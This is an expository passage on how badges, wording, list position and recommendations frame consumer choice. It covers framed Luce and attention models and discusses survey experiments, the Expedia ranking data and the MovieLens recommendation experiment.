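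The proof builds the weights from the shares. We take the shares on the page without badges as the base weights, here multiplied by ten. When only b has a badge, it outsells c by 3 to 1, so its badged weight must be 6, three times c's base weight of 2. Under Strong Luce-IIA, we would get the same weight from any other page on which b has a badge and c does not, or by comparing b with a instead. F-Regularity guarantees that this weight is no smaller than b's base weight.

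With only two options, Strong Luce-IIA places no restriction on choices, because any change in the badges affects at least one of them. Cheung and Masatlioglu add a condition for this case. The odds with both badges, multiplied by the odds with none, must equal the product of the odds on the two pages with only one badge.

Any shares that fit the framed Luce model also pass the population test, but some shares that pass the test don't fit the model. In the earlier shop example, a's share fell from 70% to 45% when either rival got a badge. With badges on both rivals, the population model allowed any share from 20% to 45%, but the framed Luce model allows only 33%. If a has a weight of 1, the total weight is 1.43 without badges and 2.22 with one. The second badge adds as much weight as the first, which brings the total to 3.02 and a's share to 1/3.02, or 33%.

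### Recovering the framing weights

The badge raises b's share by 16 points, but this is not its framing weight, because the total has grown too. Cheung and Masatlioglu's formula corrects for that:

v(b) = ρ(b, {b}) × (1 − ρ(b, ∅)) / (1 − ρ(b, {b})) − ρ(b, ∅)

= 0.4615 × 0.70 / 0.5385 − 0.30 = 0.30.

The badge doesn't change the weights of a and c, so their combined share fell from 70% to 54% because the total weight grew by a factor of 1.3. Multiplying b's new share of 46% by 1.3 gives its new weight on the old scale, about 0.60. Subtracting its base weight of 0.30 leaves a framing weight of 0.30. This scale has base weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and multiplying everything by ten gives the original 5, 3 and 2, with a framing weight of 3.

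Even with 1,000 buyers on each page, the estimate would be fairly rough. The 95% confidence interval for b's badged weight would run from 1.7 to 2.4 times its base weight, which corresponds to a framing weight between about 2 and 4.

Cheung (2022), in *Essays on Consumer Choice and Social Preference*, presents an earlier version of the model, developed with Masatlioglu, in which a recommendation multiplies an option's weight by a factor r(x) instead of adding to it. The two versions are equivalent, with r(x) = 1 + v(x)/u(x). For example, adding 3 to a weight of 3 doubles it. An advantage of the factor is that it doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. It is also closer to what statistical software reports, because a logit regression uses the logarithm of the weight, which economists call utility. Doubling b's weight adds about 0.69 to its utility, which would be the coefficient on b's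 badge.

An analyst can estimate all the weights from choices on a page without badges and, for each option, a page where only that option has a badge. Cheung and Masatlioglu show that the analyst can also put badges on several options at once, provided that every option has a badge on some page and no page has badges on all the options. For ten products, three pages could be enough: one without badges, one with badges on five products, and one with badges on the other five.

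A page with badges on everything doesn't help in the same way, because it has no unbadged option to compare the others with. But if the data include visitors who buy nothing, buying nothing can serve as the comparison, since it never has a badge. A site could also recover every weight without a badge-free page if it always put a badge on exactly one of three products and moved it around. But if b has a badge on every page, we learn only that its total weight is 6, which could be 3 + 3 or 5 + 1.

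Estimates from so few pages depend heavily on Strong Luce-IIA, and the same few pages offer little opportunity to test it.

### Simpler patterns of framing weights

In one of the three special cases of the model that Cheung and Masatlioglu discuss, a badge adds the same amount to every option, which helps weak products most in relative terms. An extra 3 raises c by 150%, from 2 to 5, but raises a by only 60%, from 5 to 8. Putting badges on everything therefore brings the shares closer together, at 42%, 32% and 26%. The larger the common amount, the closer each share gets to a third.

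If a badge multiplies every option's weight by the same factor, putting badges on all the options leaves their shares unchanged. For example, doubling all three weights keeps the shares at 50%, 30% and 20%. Analysts who add a single badge variable to an ordinary logit regression assume that the factor is the same for every option, perhaps without realising it.

An experiment that put the badge only on b could not distinguish these two cases, because adding 3 and doubling both raise b's weight from 3 to 6. Putting the badge on c instead would help, because c's share would be 38% if the badge adds 3 to its weight and 33% if the badge doubles it.

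In the remaining case, the base weights are equal and only the framing weights differ. Cheung and Masatlioglu use this case to describe customers who are indifferent between the products or know nothing about them. If each of the three pairs of headphones had a base weight of 3, each would get a third of sales without badges. A badge that added 3 to b's weight would raise b's share to half.

### Leaving the badge out of the model

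Suppose that 80% of visitors see the badge on b and 20% see no badges, but the analyst has only the total sales. The pooled shares are

a: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 38.5% = 41%

b: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 46.2% = 43%

c: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 15.4% = 16%.

An ordinary Luce model with weights of 41, 43 and 16 fits these figures perfectly, because three weights can match any three shares. The analyst therefore gets no warning from the fit. But b looks more popular than a, and the model predicts that b would keep its 43% share if the badge disappeared, when the true figure is 30%. The comparison between a and c would still be right, at 5 to 2, since neither ever has a badge. In this example, b overtakes a in the pooled data once more than about 72% of visitors see the badge.

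The error can affect other estimates if the analyst uses prices and ratings to explain the weights. Amazon's badge tends to go to cheaper, better-rated items, so an analyst who left it out would attribute some of its effect to low prices and high ratings, and might overestimate the effect of a price cut. A recommender system trained on the same sales could keep promoting b because it sold well, even though some of those sales came from the badge.

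### Badges that go to popular items

If the platform gives the badge to items that are already selling well, the estimated framing weight can be wrong even when the data record who saw the badge. Suppose the badge has no effect. In some weeks b gets good reviews, which double its base weight from 3 to 6, and the platform gives b a badge in exactly those weeks. Its share is 30% in weeks without the badge and 46% in weeks with it. These are the same figures as before, so the formula again gives a framing weight of 3, although the true value is zero.

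Checking the two conditions on the shares would not reveal the mistake, because the odds of a against c stay at 5 to 2 and neither a nor c gains share when b gets its badge. So the framed Luce model can fit the data perfectly even when the estimated framing weights have nothing to do with framing.

Adding past sales and ratings to the regression helps if they capture the changes in demand that led to the badge. They may not, because a platform often knows more about demand than an outside analyst does. The regression can also understate a badge's effect. If a platform gives badges to items that are selling poorly, a badge that raises sales may seem to do nothing.

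Random assignment avoids the problem, as it does with personalised badges. In *Does fare communication format matter?*, a survey experiment on ticket prices, Wallimann, Sticher and Weibel (2026) also require that the version one person sees does not affect what another person chooses. This is plausible in a survey that people complete separately, but less so in a marketplace where sellers have limited stock or time.

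Without an experiment, the analyst needs another source of variation unrelated to demand. For example, if a site gives badges to items rated 4.5 or higher, items just below and just above the cut-off should be similar apart from the badge.

### Wording and labels in survey experiments

Researchers have more control over frames in a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people make repeated choices between hypothetical options. Each option combines attributes, such as a price and a travel time, and a logit model estimates how much each attribute contributes to utility. To create a frame, researchers usually reword an attribute for every option, so the frame tends to change how much weight people give that attribute, whereas a badge adds weight to a single option.

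In *You've Been Framed*, Quaife and Chiandet (2025) surveyed 752 women using contraception. Each woman chose eight times between two hypothetical contraceptives that differed in effectiveness, how often women would take them and whether they were hormonal. Some participants read, for instance, that 95% of women would not become pregnant in a year, and others read that 5% would. Each percentage point of effectiveness added 0.72 to utility with the negative wording but only about 0.59, or 18% less, with the positive wording.

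The wording therefore changes the trade-offs a researcher would report. In the same model, being non-hormonal was worth 2.33 units of utility. Dividing this by the utility of one percentage point of effectiveness under each wording implies that women would give up 3.2 points of effectiveness for a non-hormonal method if they read the negative wording, and 3.9 points if they read the positive one.

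Quaife and Chiandet also varied the period, showing effectiveness over one year or three. A method that is 95% effective over one year is 86% effective over three, since 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.86. Participants gave effectiveness 10% less weight in the three-year version. Quaife and Chiandet note that this is very close to the drop we would expect if women discounted future benefits at 3.5% a year, the rate in British guidelines for health spending. The match could be a coincidence, because people also tend to misjudge how risks build up over time.

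The survey software could not randomise the wording, so women whose age was an even number saw the positive version and the others saw the negative one. This seems a reasonable substitute, since contraceptive preferences probably don't depend on whether someone's age is odd or even, and the two groups had similar characteristics. But the participants were mostly young, and Quaife and Chiandet acknowledge that particular birth cohorts could have been concentrated in one group.

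Wallimann and colleagues surveyed 1,082 public transport passengers in Switzerland and randomised how the fares were displayed. Each passenger answered eight questions about trips they had recently made, choosing between two hypothetical alternatives or deciding not to travel by public transport. Half the passengers saw the new fares as amounts, a quarter saw the difference from their actual fare in francs, and a quarter saw it as a percentage. For a trip that had cost 43.25 francs, a passenger might see "CHF 59.20", "CHF 15.95 more expensive" or "37% more expensive".

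Overall, the format had no detectable effect on how much passengers cared about price. But it did have an effect for trips that had cost no more than the median of 11.93 francs. On these trips, each extra franc reduced utility by 0.304 when passengers saw percentages and by 0.214 when they saw other formats. If two otherwise identical connections differed by 2 francs, about 65% of passengers would take the cheaper one when shown percentages, compared with about 61% when shown another format.

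Wallimann and colleagues also report that percentages make passengers more sensitive to price when the discount is below about 47% and less sensitive when it is above. In their final model, however, this threshold applies to trips with above-median fares. For cheaper trips, the same coefficients imply a threshold of about 90%, larger than any discount in the survey. An operator that relied on the 47% figure for short urban trips could stop showing percentages for discounts where they still make passengers more sensitive to price.

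A frame can also affect how consistently people answer. Logit coefficients measure tastes relative to random noise, so if one version of a survey produces more erratic answers, all its coefficients shrink by the same factor. Researchers call this a difference in scale, which is easy to mistake for a change in tastes.

Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?*, separated the two in a survey of 230 people in Beijing, who chose between travelling by car, taxi, public transport and car sharing. Some questions showed the name of each mode as a column heading, and others showed it as a row in the table of attributes. They also varied how they generated the questions. In one design each mode appeared exactly once, while in the other the same mode could appear twice with different prices and times.

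They first tested whether all four versions were consistent with the same tastes, allowing each version its own level of noise. The test statistic was 29.6, well below the 54.57 needed to reject this. They then tested whether the level of noise was also the same and rejected that, with a statistic of 12.4 against a threshold of 7.82. The coefficients were about a quarter smaller when the same mode could appear twice, but moving the names on the page made no significant difference to the noise.

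Putting the names in the headings slightly raised participants' willingness to pay for car sharing, by about 2.3 yuan. With only 690 answers for each version, the survey could have missed modest differences in tastes.

The distinction between scale and tastes matters for the other two surveys. Quaife and Chiandet let the wording change only the weight on effectiveness, and Wallimann and colleagues let the format change only the weight on price. If a frame made all the answers noisier, some of that noise would appear in these results as a lower weight on the one attribute allowed to vary. Letting the scale vary as well would have helped check for this.

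Removing the names can have a larger effect. Jin and colleagues cite a Dutch survey on bowel cancer screening in which naming the tests influenced people's choices and drew attention away from the other attributes. Researchers may still have reason to include the names, because people deciding whether to have a test in real life know which test it is. *Preferences for colorectal cancer screening strategies* defends naming the tests because the names can provoke feelings, such as anxiety about an endoscopy, that a list of attributes cannot convey.

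Even the instructions can change the results. In *Framing the Default*, 74.9% of participants preferred the cheaper of two medications when asked to choose one, but only 58.4% did when asked to reject one. Neither medication gained or lost a mark, so the framed Luce model would need a separate set of weights for each instruction.

### Where the logit form goes wrong

Under Strong Luce-IIA, a new badge takes the same proportion of buyers from every rival. When b gets its badge, a and c each lose 23% of their sales. But if b and c were similar cheap earbuds and a was an expensive pair of studio headphones, we would expect c to lose a larger proportion of its sales than a.

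The nested logit model allows for this by grouping similar options so that they compete more closely with each other. Suppose we group b with c, set the parameter for how distinct they are to 0.5 (where 1 would give the ordinary logit), and choose the badge's effect so that b again reaches 46%. The nested model then leaves a with 42% and c with 12%, compared with 38% and 15% in the framed Luce model. Both models match b's sales with and without the badge, but they differ in how much of b's gain comes from each rival. We can tell which model is right from the odds of a against c, which rise from 2.5 to about 3.5 in the nested model but stay at 2.5 in the framed Luce model.

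Mixed logit instead lets the weights vary from person to person. Each person may follow the Luce formula even though the population does not, because people who abandon option a when option b gets a badge may have different tastes from those who stay with a. Quaife and Chiandet used this model, as did Jin and colleagues.

Mixed logit can also describe how people differ in their response to frames. Quaife and Chiandet estimated that the positive wording lowered the weight on effectiveness by 0.13 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across women. If the effects follow a normal distribution, as the model assumes, about one woman in ten would give effectiveness more weight with the positive wording. Nobody's answers show this directly, because each woman saw only one of the two wordings.

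Cheung and Masatlioglu leave richer versions of their model, such as nested logit and probit, to future work. Probit allows the unobserved parts of people's preferences for different options to be correlated. In either model, an analyst could add the effect of a badge to the utility of the option that carries it. If that effect were never negative for anyone, the choices would still pass the population test.

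These extensions change how buyers move between options, but they still assume that people compare everything on sale.

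## Framing that changes what people notice

Many shoppers never look at most of what a site sells, so a badge can raise an item's sales just by drawing attention to it, even if the badge doesn't make the item seem better. Cheung's thesis, which contains an early version of the framed Luce model, also includes a model of this effect called informational recommendation, again developed with Masatlioglu.

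In this model, each person has a fixed ranking of the options and an unprompted choice, which is what they buy when nothing has a badge. It might be the brand they bought last time, or the best of the few items they happened to notice. When some options get badges, the person looks at all the badged options, compares them with the unprompted choice and picks their favourite. In symbols, someone whose unprompted choice is a picks the highest-ranked option in F ∪ {a}, where the framed set F contains the options with badges. Badges never leave this person worse off by their own ranking, because they can always stay with a.

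### A pattern that attention cannot produce

Suppose a shopper buys product a when nothing has a badge, product b when only b has one, and a again when both do. Cheung and Masatlioglu's frame-dependent utility model allows this because the badge on b can raise its utility above that of a without a badge, and a badge on a can then raise a's utility above b's. The shopper with the three pairs of headphones made the same choices with x and y.

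The attention model rules out a return to *a* when both options have badges. The first purchase shows that the shopper chooses *a* unprompted, and so knows about it with or without a badge. The second purchase shows that the shopper prefers *b* to *a* after comparing them. When both have badges, the shopper compares the same two options and should pick *b* again.

Cheung calls the violated condition the Sandwich Property. If a person picks an option when a small set is framed, and picks it again when a larger set containing the small one is framed, they must also pick it when any set in between is framed. Here {b} lies between the empty set and {a, b}, so a shopper who picks a when nothing is framed and when both options are framed must also pick a when only b is framed. Cheung proves that, if the data include every framed set of up to three options, choices fit the attention model exactly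 when they satisfy both this property and Independence of Irrelevant Framed Alternatives.

The value model needs only the second of these conditions, so it can reproduce any pattern of choices that the attention model can. The attention model allows fewer patterns (four with two options and 15 with three, compared with six and 33 for the value model) because the fallback must come last on a shopper's priority list. In the attention model, a badge alone will not make a person buy an option they like less than the fallback. One person's choices can therefore rule out attention as the only channel, but they cannot rule out value in favour of attention.

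Even the first conclusion depends on people looking at every badged option. When a and b both have badges, a shopper who prefers b might buy a because they missed b's badge. This would violate the Sandwich Property even though the shopper's values hadn't changed.

### Two explanations for the same sales

For a population, Cheung combines the attention model with the Luce formula. Let d(x) be the share of people whose unprompted choice is x, and let u(x) be a weight for how much people like x once they compare it with other options. As before, u of a set is the sum of the weights in it. Then

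ρ(x, F) = Σ d(z) × u(x) / u(F ∪ {z}), over all options z, if x is in F,

ρ(x, F) = d(x) × u(x) / u(F ∪ {x}) if it is not.

The second line is shorter because an option without a badge sells only to people who would have bought it unprompted.

Suppose that, without prompting, 80% of shoppers choose a and 20% choose b, but people who compare the two like them equally. A badge on b makes the first group compare them, and half of that group, or 40% of all shoppers, switch to b. The other 20% were already buying b, so its share rises to 60%.

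The framed Luce model fits these figures just as well. It gives a and b base weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and adds 1 to b's weight for the badge, which makes b's share 1.2/2.0, or 60%. An analyst using this model would conclude that b is much less attractive than a and that the badge multiplies b's appeal by six. Under the attention model, b is as good as a, but most shoppers overlooked it when it had no badge.

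Putting a badge only on option a doesn't distinguish between the models either. Half of the 20% who would have bought b switch to a, which raises a's share to 90%, and a framing weight of 1 for a produces the same share. The models predict different shares only when both options have badges.

| Badges on | Share of a, attention model | Share of a, framed Luce model |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 80% | 80% |
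| b | 40% | 40% |
| a | 90% | 90% |
| a and b | 50% | 60% |

With both badges, everyone compares the two options, which split the market. In the framed Luce model, option a has a weight of 1.8 and the other option has 1.2, so a keeps 60% of the market.

If a's actual share with both badges were 50%, the framed Luce model would be wrong, but badges could still work by changing values. In a more varied population, badges that change values could produce any share for a between 40% and 90%, given the other three rows. A share of 60% would rule out the attention model for any mix of tastes. With two options, a's badge can win over only the people who prefer a but would buy b unprompted. They make up 10% of shoppers, and a's badge wins them over whether or not b has one too. Under the attention model, a's share with both badges must therefore be 50%, which is the 40% it gets when only b has a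 badge plus this 10%. With 1,000 buyers on each page, the standard error of this comparison would be about 2.7 points, small enough to detect a 10-point gap.

The two-option market from the discussion of choice types fails this test. Putting a badge only on option a raised its share by 10 points, so under the attention model it should also have added 10 points when option b already had a badge. Instead, it raised a's share by 30 points, from 10% to 40%, so at least 20 of every 100 shoppers respond to badges in a way that attention alone cannot explain.

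For larger markets, Cheung adds a requirement to the population test. The Block-Marschak sums must still be non-negative, and q(a, F) must also be at least y(a, F∖{a}) whenever option a has a badge in F. In the attention model, the badge doesn't change how people rank the option, so everyone counted in y(a, F∖{a}) must also be counted in q(a, F).

If the attention model with Luce weights is right, an analyst can estimate it from just two pages. A page without badges gives every d(x), and a page with a badge on only one option gives every weight. For each of the other products, the analyst divides the share of buyers who stayed with it by the share who left it for the badged option, which gives its weight relative to that option's. In the example, 40% stayed with a and 40% left for b, so a and b have equal weights. The framed Luce model, by contrast, requires each product to have a badge on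 some page.

With three or more options, a single badge may be enough to tell these two models apart. Suppose the unprompted shares of a, b and c are 50%, 30% and 20%, and their weights are 3, 3 and 1. A badge on b then cuts a's share by half, to 25%, and c's by three-quarters, to 5%. The odds of a against c rise from 2.5 to 5, whereas in the framed Luce model they would stay at 2.5. These odds can also change when similar products compete closely, as in the nested logit, so a change does not prove that attention is limited.

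Two pages provide enough data only if we assume that what people buy unprompted is unrelated to what they like. Cheung acknowledges that this may be false, since people who buy Coke by default may also be more likely to prefer soft drinks to sparkling water. The general population version drops the assumption but requires more than two pages.

### When people can miss the frame

A more realistic model would let people overlook an advertisement or a badge. Manzini and Mariotti (2014) supplied the basic idea in *Stochastic choice and consideration sets*. In their model, a person notices each available option with some probability and then picks the best of those noticed. They showed that choice probabilities are enough to infer both the person's ranking and the probability of noticing each option.

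Bhattacharya, Mukherjee and Sonal (2021), in *Frame-based stochastic choice rule*, assign attention probabilities to frames instead of options. Frames are features such as advertisements and types of packaging, and several options can share one. The probability of choosing an option x is the probability that x's frame attracts the person's attention and that no frame of a better option does. If a better option has the same frame as x, the probability of choosing x is zero.

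Suppose someone prefers cereal a to b and b to c. They notice the plain box of a 30% of the time and, independently, an advertisement showing both b and c 60% of the time. They buy a with probability 30% and b with probability 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. They never buy c, because whenever they notice c they also notice b, which they prefer. The remaining 28% of the time, they notice neither frame and buy nothing. If c had a separate advertisement that was just as noticeable, and they noticed it independently of the other frames, they would buy c with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 17%.

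So the maker of a weaker product gains nothing from appearing under the same banner as a better one. In practice, the weaker product would rarely have zero sales, because the rule describes one person's ranking, and some other customers would prefer c to b.

The frames in this rule attract attention but don't help a person evaluate the options. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) contrasts them with attributes that do, such as a phone's screen or camera. In its example, a shopper pays attention to one attribute with probability 0.6 and to another with probability 0.9. Phone x is best on the first, y is best on the second, and z is worst on both. If a phone gets credit only where it ranks first, and the probabilities multiply across attributes, the shopper buys y 18% of the time and nothing 78% of the time. If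 the shopper instead averages over the attributes and gives credit for second place too, they buy y 32.5% of the time and nothing 25% of the time. Measuring attention therefore isn't enough to predict what people will buy, because that also depends on how they combine what they notice.

In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) tested whether people overlook options. They collected 12,297 choices between gambles from 2,135 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Together, the participants faced every possible menu. To understand the gambles, they had to solve a simple puzzle, which came in three levels of difficulty. They could always take a poor default option without solving anything.

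When Aguiar and colleagues pooled the three levels, they rejected the random utility model, in which everyone compares everything on the menu. They could not reject logit attention combined with tastes that vary from person to person. In logit attention, each possible consideration set has a weight, and the chance that someone considers a set is its weight divided by the total weight of all the available sets.

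When each difficulty level was fitted separately, the random utility model could explain the choices at the easy and hard levels but not the intermediate one. However, it could fit both the easy and hard levels only if participants' tastes changed with the difficulty of the puzzle, which is implausible because the gambles stayed the same. Logit attention could explain all three levels with the same tastes and different amounts of attention. By its estimates, 24.07% of people may have missed their best option at the hard level because they didn't consider every option, compared with 17.34% at the intermediate level and 3.76% at the easy one.

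The results gave less support to Manzini and Mariotti's assumption that people notice each option independently of the others. Even with varied tastes, their model was consistent with the data only at the hard level. Models of badges that build on it, including the frame-based rule, may therefore need to let attention to one item depend on attention to others. The experiment varied menus and effort, not frames, so it supports the idea that people overlook options but does not show how well a badge corrects this.

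### Position in a list of hotels

Click records provide more direct evidence because they show which items people inspected before buying. If a frame works only through attention, it should change which items people inspect but not how often they buy the items they have inspected. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) tested this for position in a list, using an experiment run by the travel site Expedia.

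Expedia normally puts the most relevant hotels at the top, so hotels in higher positions also tend to be better. During the experiment, some users instead saw hotels in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches between November 2012 and June 2013. About 31% of them used the random order, and a typical search displayed 27 hotels.

When hotels were listed in random order, those near the top still received more clicks. Hotels in the first five positions were 6.2 percentage points more likely to be clicked than those below position 20, when the average for all hotels was only about 4%. The advantage was 2.7 points for positions 6 to 10 and 1.4 points for 11 to 15. But once someone had clicked on a hotel, its position had no detectable effect on whether they booked it. The estimated difference between the top five and those below position 20 was 0.01 percentage points.

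This is what we would expect from the attention channel, but it doesn't quite prove that position has no effect on value. About 7% of clicks under the random order led to a booking, and the 95% confidence interval extends about half a percentage point either way, so the data can't rule out a small effect. People who click far down a list may also be keener to book, or may have spotted an unusually attractive hotel, which could hide a small boost to the value of hotels at the top.

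In Expedia's usual order, hotels near the top got more clicks and more bookings per click. Without data from the random order, an analyst could easily have concluded that a high position makes people like a hotel more.

Badges may work differently from positions. In the freelance marketplace experiment by Bairathi, Zhang and Lambrecht, the badge raised sales more than clicks, so sales per click rose by about 12%. The badge therefore also made people more likely to buy after clicking, unless it attracted people who were already readier to buy.

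Ursu used a model of search by the economist Martin Weitzman to express the effect of position in dollars. A shopper can see each hotel's price, star rating and review score in the list but has to click to learn more, which takes effort. The shopper clicks first on the hotel with the best combination of visible appeal and low effort, and stops when the best hotel found so far is better than what they could expect from inspecting another. Ursu assumed that position affects only the effort. In the journal version of *The Power of Rankings*, each place further down the list adds effort equivalent to $1.92 on average. The estimate in the thesis was $2.64. Both figures are small compared with the average room price of about $160, and well below earlier estimates made without experimental data, which went as high as $35.

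Expedia released only searches with at least one click and included a disproportionate number that ended in a booking, so the data leave out people who glanced at a random list and gave up. Those people may have disliked searching more than the people who remained did, in which case the $1.92 estimate would be too low for Expedia's users as a whole.

### What people believe about the top of a list

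The estimate may also be too high. Shoppers may click on the first hotel because they expect it to be better, not because it takes less effort to reach. Expedia did not tell users that it had shuffled the hotels, so users who trusted its rankings could have kept trusting them. Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024), in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, argue that researchers cannot separate search costs from such beliefs by randomizing the order without telling shoppers.

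Ursu had anticipated part of this objection. In many searches, Expedia put an advertisement for an unnamed discounted hotel in position 5, which moved the fifth hotel to position 6. That hotel was still fifth in Expedia's ranking, so expectations about its quality should not have changed. Its click rate was about 1.8 percentage points lower, or 2.1 points lower after adjusting for hotel and search characteristics. This suggests that physical position matters. However, the 1.8-point estimate is only marginally distinguishable from zero, and the argument holds only if shoppers skip the advertisement when judging where a hotel ranks. Shoppers who expect less from anything further down the page would also click less.

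Fong and colleagues separated the two explanations in an online experiment with 961 participants. Each participant made ten choices, each from a new list of ten products. A product was worth the sum of two bonuses. The first, averaging 20 points, was visible in the list. The second, averaging 40, appeared only after a click, which deducted one point. One group knew that its lists were in random order. A second group also saw random lists but wasn't told so. A third, also given no explanation, saw lists that mostly put products with high hidden bonuses near the top.

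Participants in all three groups favoured products at the top of the list. One group knew the order was random, so its members had no reason to expect a higher bonus from the top products, and their preference must reflect effort or habits of attention. In both groups with a random order, moving a product down one place reduced clicks as much as taking 0.3 points off its visible bonus. In the group with sorted lists, whose members gradually learned that the top products were better, it reduced clicks as much as taking off 0.55 points. So a little over half of the position effect in that group came from effort or habits of attention, and the rest from beliefs about which products were better.

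The two groups with a random order behaved alike, which counts against the idea that people bring strong beliefs about rankings to any list they see. But Expedia's users were already familiar with its lists. In a second study, closer to their situation, Fong and colleagues let participants get used to sorted lists, then switched to a random order without telling them. The stronger preference for the top persisted after the switch, so an analyst who assumed the later rounds measured only search costs would have overestimated those costs.

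The distinction affects predictions about changes to a platform's ranking. People who click at the top to save effort will keep doing so even when the products there get worse, while people who click there because they expect better products will eventually learn to look elsewhere. Fong and colleagues considered a platform that moves the worst products for consumers into the top two places. Using search costs from a short experiment that ignored beliefs, they predicted a 3.3% loss in consumer surplus, the value people get from their choices minus those costs. When their model allowed for learning, the predicted loss was 0.84%.

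The same problem affects estimates of how much a better ranking would help. In the thesis, Ursu estimated that sorting hotels by their estimated value to shoppers would be worth an average of $28.69 per consumer, and that at least 40% of this gain would come from lower search costs. If some of what was measured as search costs was actually the effect of beliefs, the estimate for that part of the gain is probably too high, although we can't tell from the laboratory results by how much. How much of the position effect is due to beliefs will depend on how reliable a site's rankings have been and how often people have used them.

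Telling users that the order is random would remove their beliefs about items at the top, but few companies are likely to want to. Fong and colleagues suggest running experiments long enough for people to learn the new order and using only the later data, or asking shoppers directly what they expect from items at the top. Shoppers who expect those items to be better are treating position as evidence of quality, and they may treat a badge the same way.

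## Framing that tells people something about quality

A recommendation can change what a person believes about an item, even one they had already noticed. Suppose a film fan expects to give an unseen film 3 stars out of 5, and a site then predicts a rating of 4. The fan's new estimate should fall between the two. How far it moves from 3 depends on how sure the fan was and how accurate they think the site is.

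If the fan's belief and the site's error both follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives the answer:

new expectation = old expectation + k × (site's prediction − old expectation),

k = variance of the fan's belief / (variance of the fan's belief + variance of the site's error).

If both variances are 1, k is 0.5 and the fan now expects 3.5 stars. For a second fan, who has read several reviews and has a variance of 0.25, k is 0.2 and the expected rating rises only to 3.2. The recommendation also makes both fans more certain, cutting the first fan's variance from 1 to 0.5 but the second fan's only from 0.25 to 0.2. If people dislike uncertainty, this added certainty makes the film more appealing even when the site predicts the rating they already expected.

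A badge is less detailed than a predicted rating, because a shopper learns from it only that an item qualified. Suppose a shop sells 100 pairs of headphones, 20 of them excellent, and gives badges to 15 of the excellent pairs and 5 others. A shopper who knows this should think that a pair with a badge has a 75% chance of being excellent, and that a pair without one has a chance of about 6%. If no pairs had badges, or if all of them did, the chance would be 20% for every pair, because badges would not distinguish one pair from another. In the framed Luce model, by contrast, a badge adds the same weight to an option however many other options have one.

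In this example, the badges make some pairs look better and others worse, but the average chance stays at 20%. A shopper who already knows the overall quality of the shop's range has no reason to think better of it because some items have badges, unless the badges also reveal something about the shop.

Differences in taste complicate what people can learn about quality from recommendations. *A Theory of Recommendations* (Benkert and Schmutzler, 2024) models products with two features that people weigh differently, and previous buyers recommend whatever they liked enough. Suppose that out of ten films, one has both a good story and good effects, one has neither, four have only good effects and four have only a good story. Everyone recommends the film with both, and nobody recommends the film with neither. A film with only good effects gets recommendations from 80% of viewers, and a film with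 only a good story gets them from 10%.

Now suppose a good story is worth 0.9 to someone and good effects are worth 0.1. A random film is worth 0.5 to this person on average. A film that a random viewer recommends is worth only 0.37, because about 70% of such films have good effects and a poor story. A film that the viewer advises against is worth 0.61. This person should do the opposite of what most viewers suggest, so for them a recommendation has a negative v, which Cheung and Masatlioglu's models do not allow.

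*Beyond the Stars* (2026) reports an online experiment on the same problem. When participants agreed about which products were better, ratings raised their earnings. When tastes differed, average ratings did not change overall earnings but shifted money towards whichever type of consumer the early ratings happened to favour. Showing people ratings from their own type or giving them algorithmic recommendations restored the gains, but delaying the release of ratings did not.

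A seller's motives can also make a recommendation less informative. *Inflated Recommendations* (2025) analyses firms that recommend a product to some of the consumers it does not suit. If a product suits half of a firm's customers and the firm recommends it only to them, it suits everyone who receives the recommendation. If the firm also recommends it to a fifth of the others, it suits only 83% of those who receive the recommendation.

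### Whether a response to evidence is a framing effect

Salant and Rubinstein would not call a mark a frame if it carries real information, but the broader definition used here includes such marks. Under either definition, if a badge adds 3 to the weight of b because buyers have learned that b is reliable, their choices with the badge are better evidence of what they want than their choices without it.

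This argument holds only if the badge gives buyers new information. On the freelance marketplace studied by Bairathi and colleagues, the search results already showed each service's price and average rating, which the algorithm used to award the badge, as well as its number of ratings. A buyer who had weighed these figures carefully would learn little from the badge unless they thought the platform had better data or judgement. So the 40.6% rise in sales suggests that many buyers either trusted the platform's assessment over their own or had not fully used the figures shown. For the second group, the badge is a convenient summary of evidence they already had, which makes it hard to classify as purely information or purely framing.

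Researchers can test whether people are responding to information. Such a response should be larger among those who know less about the item, and should disappear if people learn that the site assigns its marks at random. Fong and colleagues used such a disclosure to separate the effects of beliefs and effort in lists. Researchers can also ask people what they expect before and after they see a recommendation.

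### Recommended films on MovieLens

MovieLens is a non-commercial website where people rate films and get suggestions for what to watch next. It does not stream films. Its home page begins with a row of eight "top picks", each with the rating the site predicts the user will give it. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with just over 1,000 users that varied these picks for about six months in 2021.

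For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and grouped them into trios with similar predictions. They randomly assigned one film from each trio to a recommended set, one to an exposure-only set and one to a control set. The top picks came only from the recommended set. When users returned to the site, they saw a survey with the titles and posters of ten films from the recommended and exposure-only sets. The researchers asked what rating users expected to give each film and how certain they were.

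Users therefore saw exposure-only films in the survey but not among the top picks, and control films in neither place. Comparing exposure-only films with control films shows the effect of merely noticing a film, and comparing recommended films with exposure-only films shows what a recommendation adds to that effect.

MovieLens has no record of what people watch, so Aridor and colleagues measured viewing in two ways. The simpler measure counts every film a user rated. The stricter one counts a film only if the user had previously marked it as unwatched or gave a viewing date during the experiment. The table covers trios with at least one film the site had shown the user as part of the experiment.

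| Share of films watched | Control | Exposure only | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter measure | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Simpler measure | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% |

Recommendations clearly increased viewing. Exposure accounts for a tenth of the increase on the stricter measure and nearly half on the simpler one. The stricter measure is more convincing because the survey asked users to rate any listed film they had already seen, so a film could gain a rating just by appearing in the survey, even if the user had watched it years earlier.

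The stricter measure may still understate the effect of exposure, since some exposure-only films in these trios never came up in a survey. Among films that did come up, users watched 2.7% of those the site recommended and 1.5% of those it did not. This difference of 1.2 percentage points is the better estimate of what a recommendation adds to exposure.

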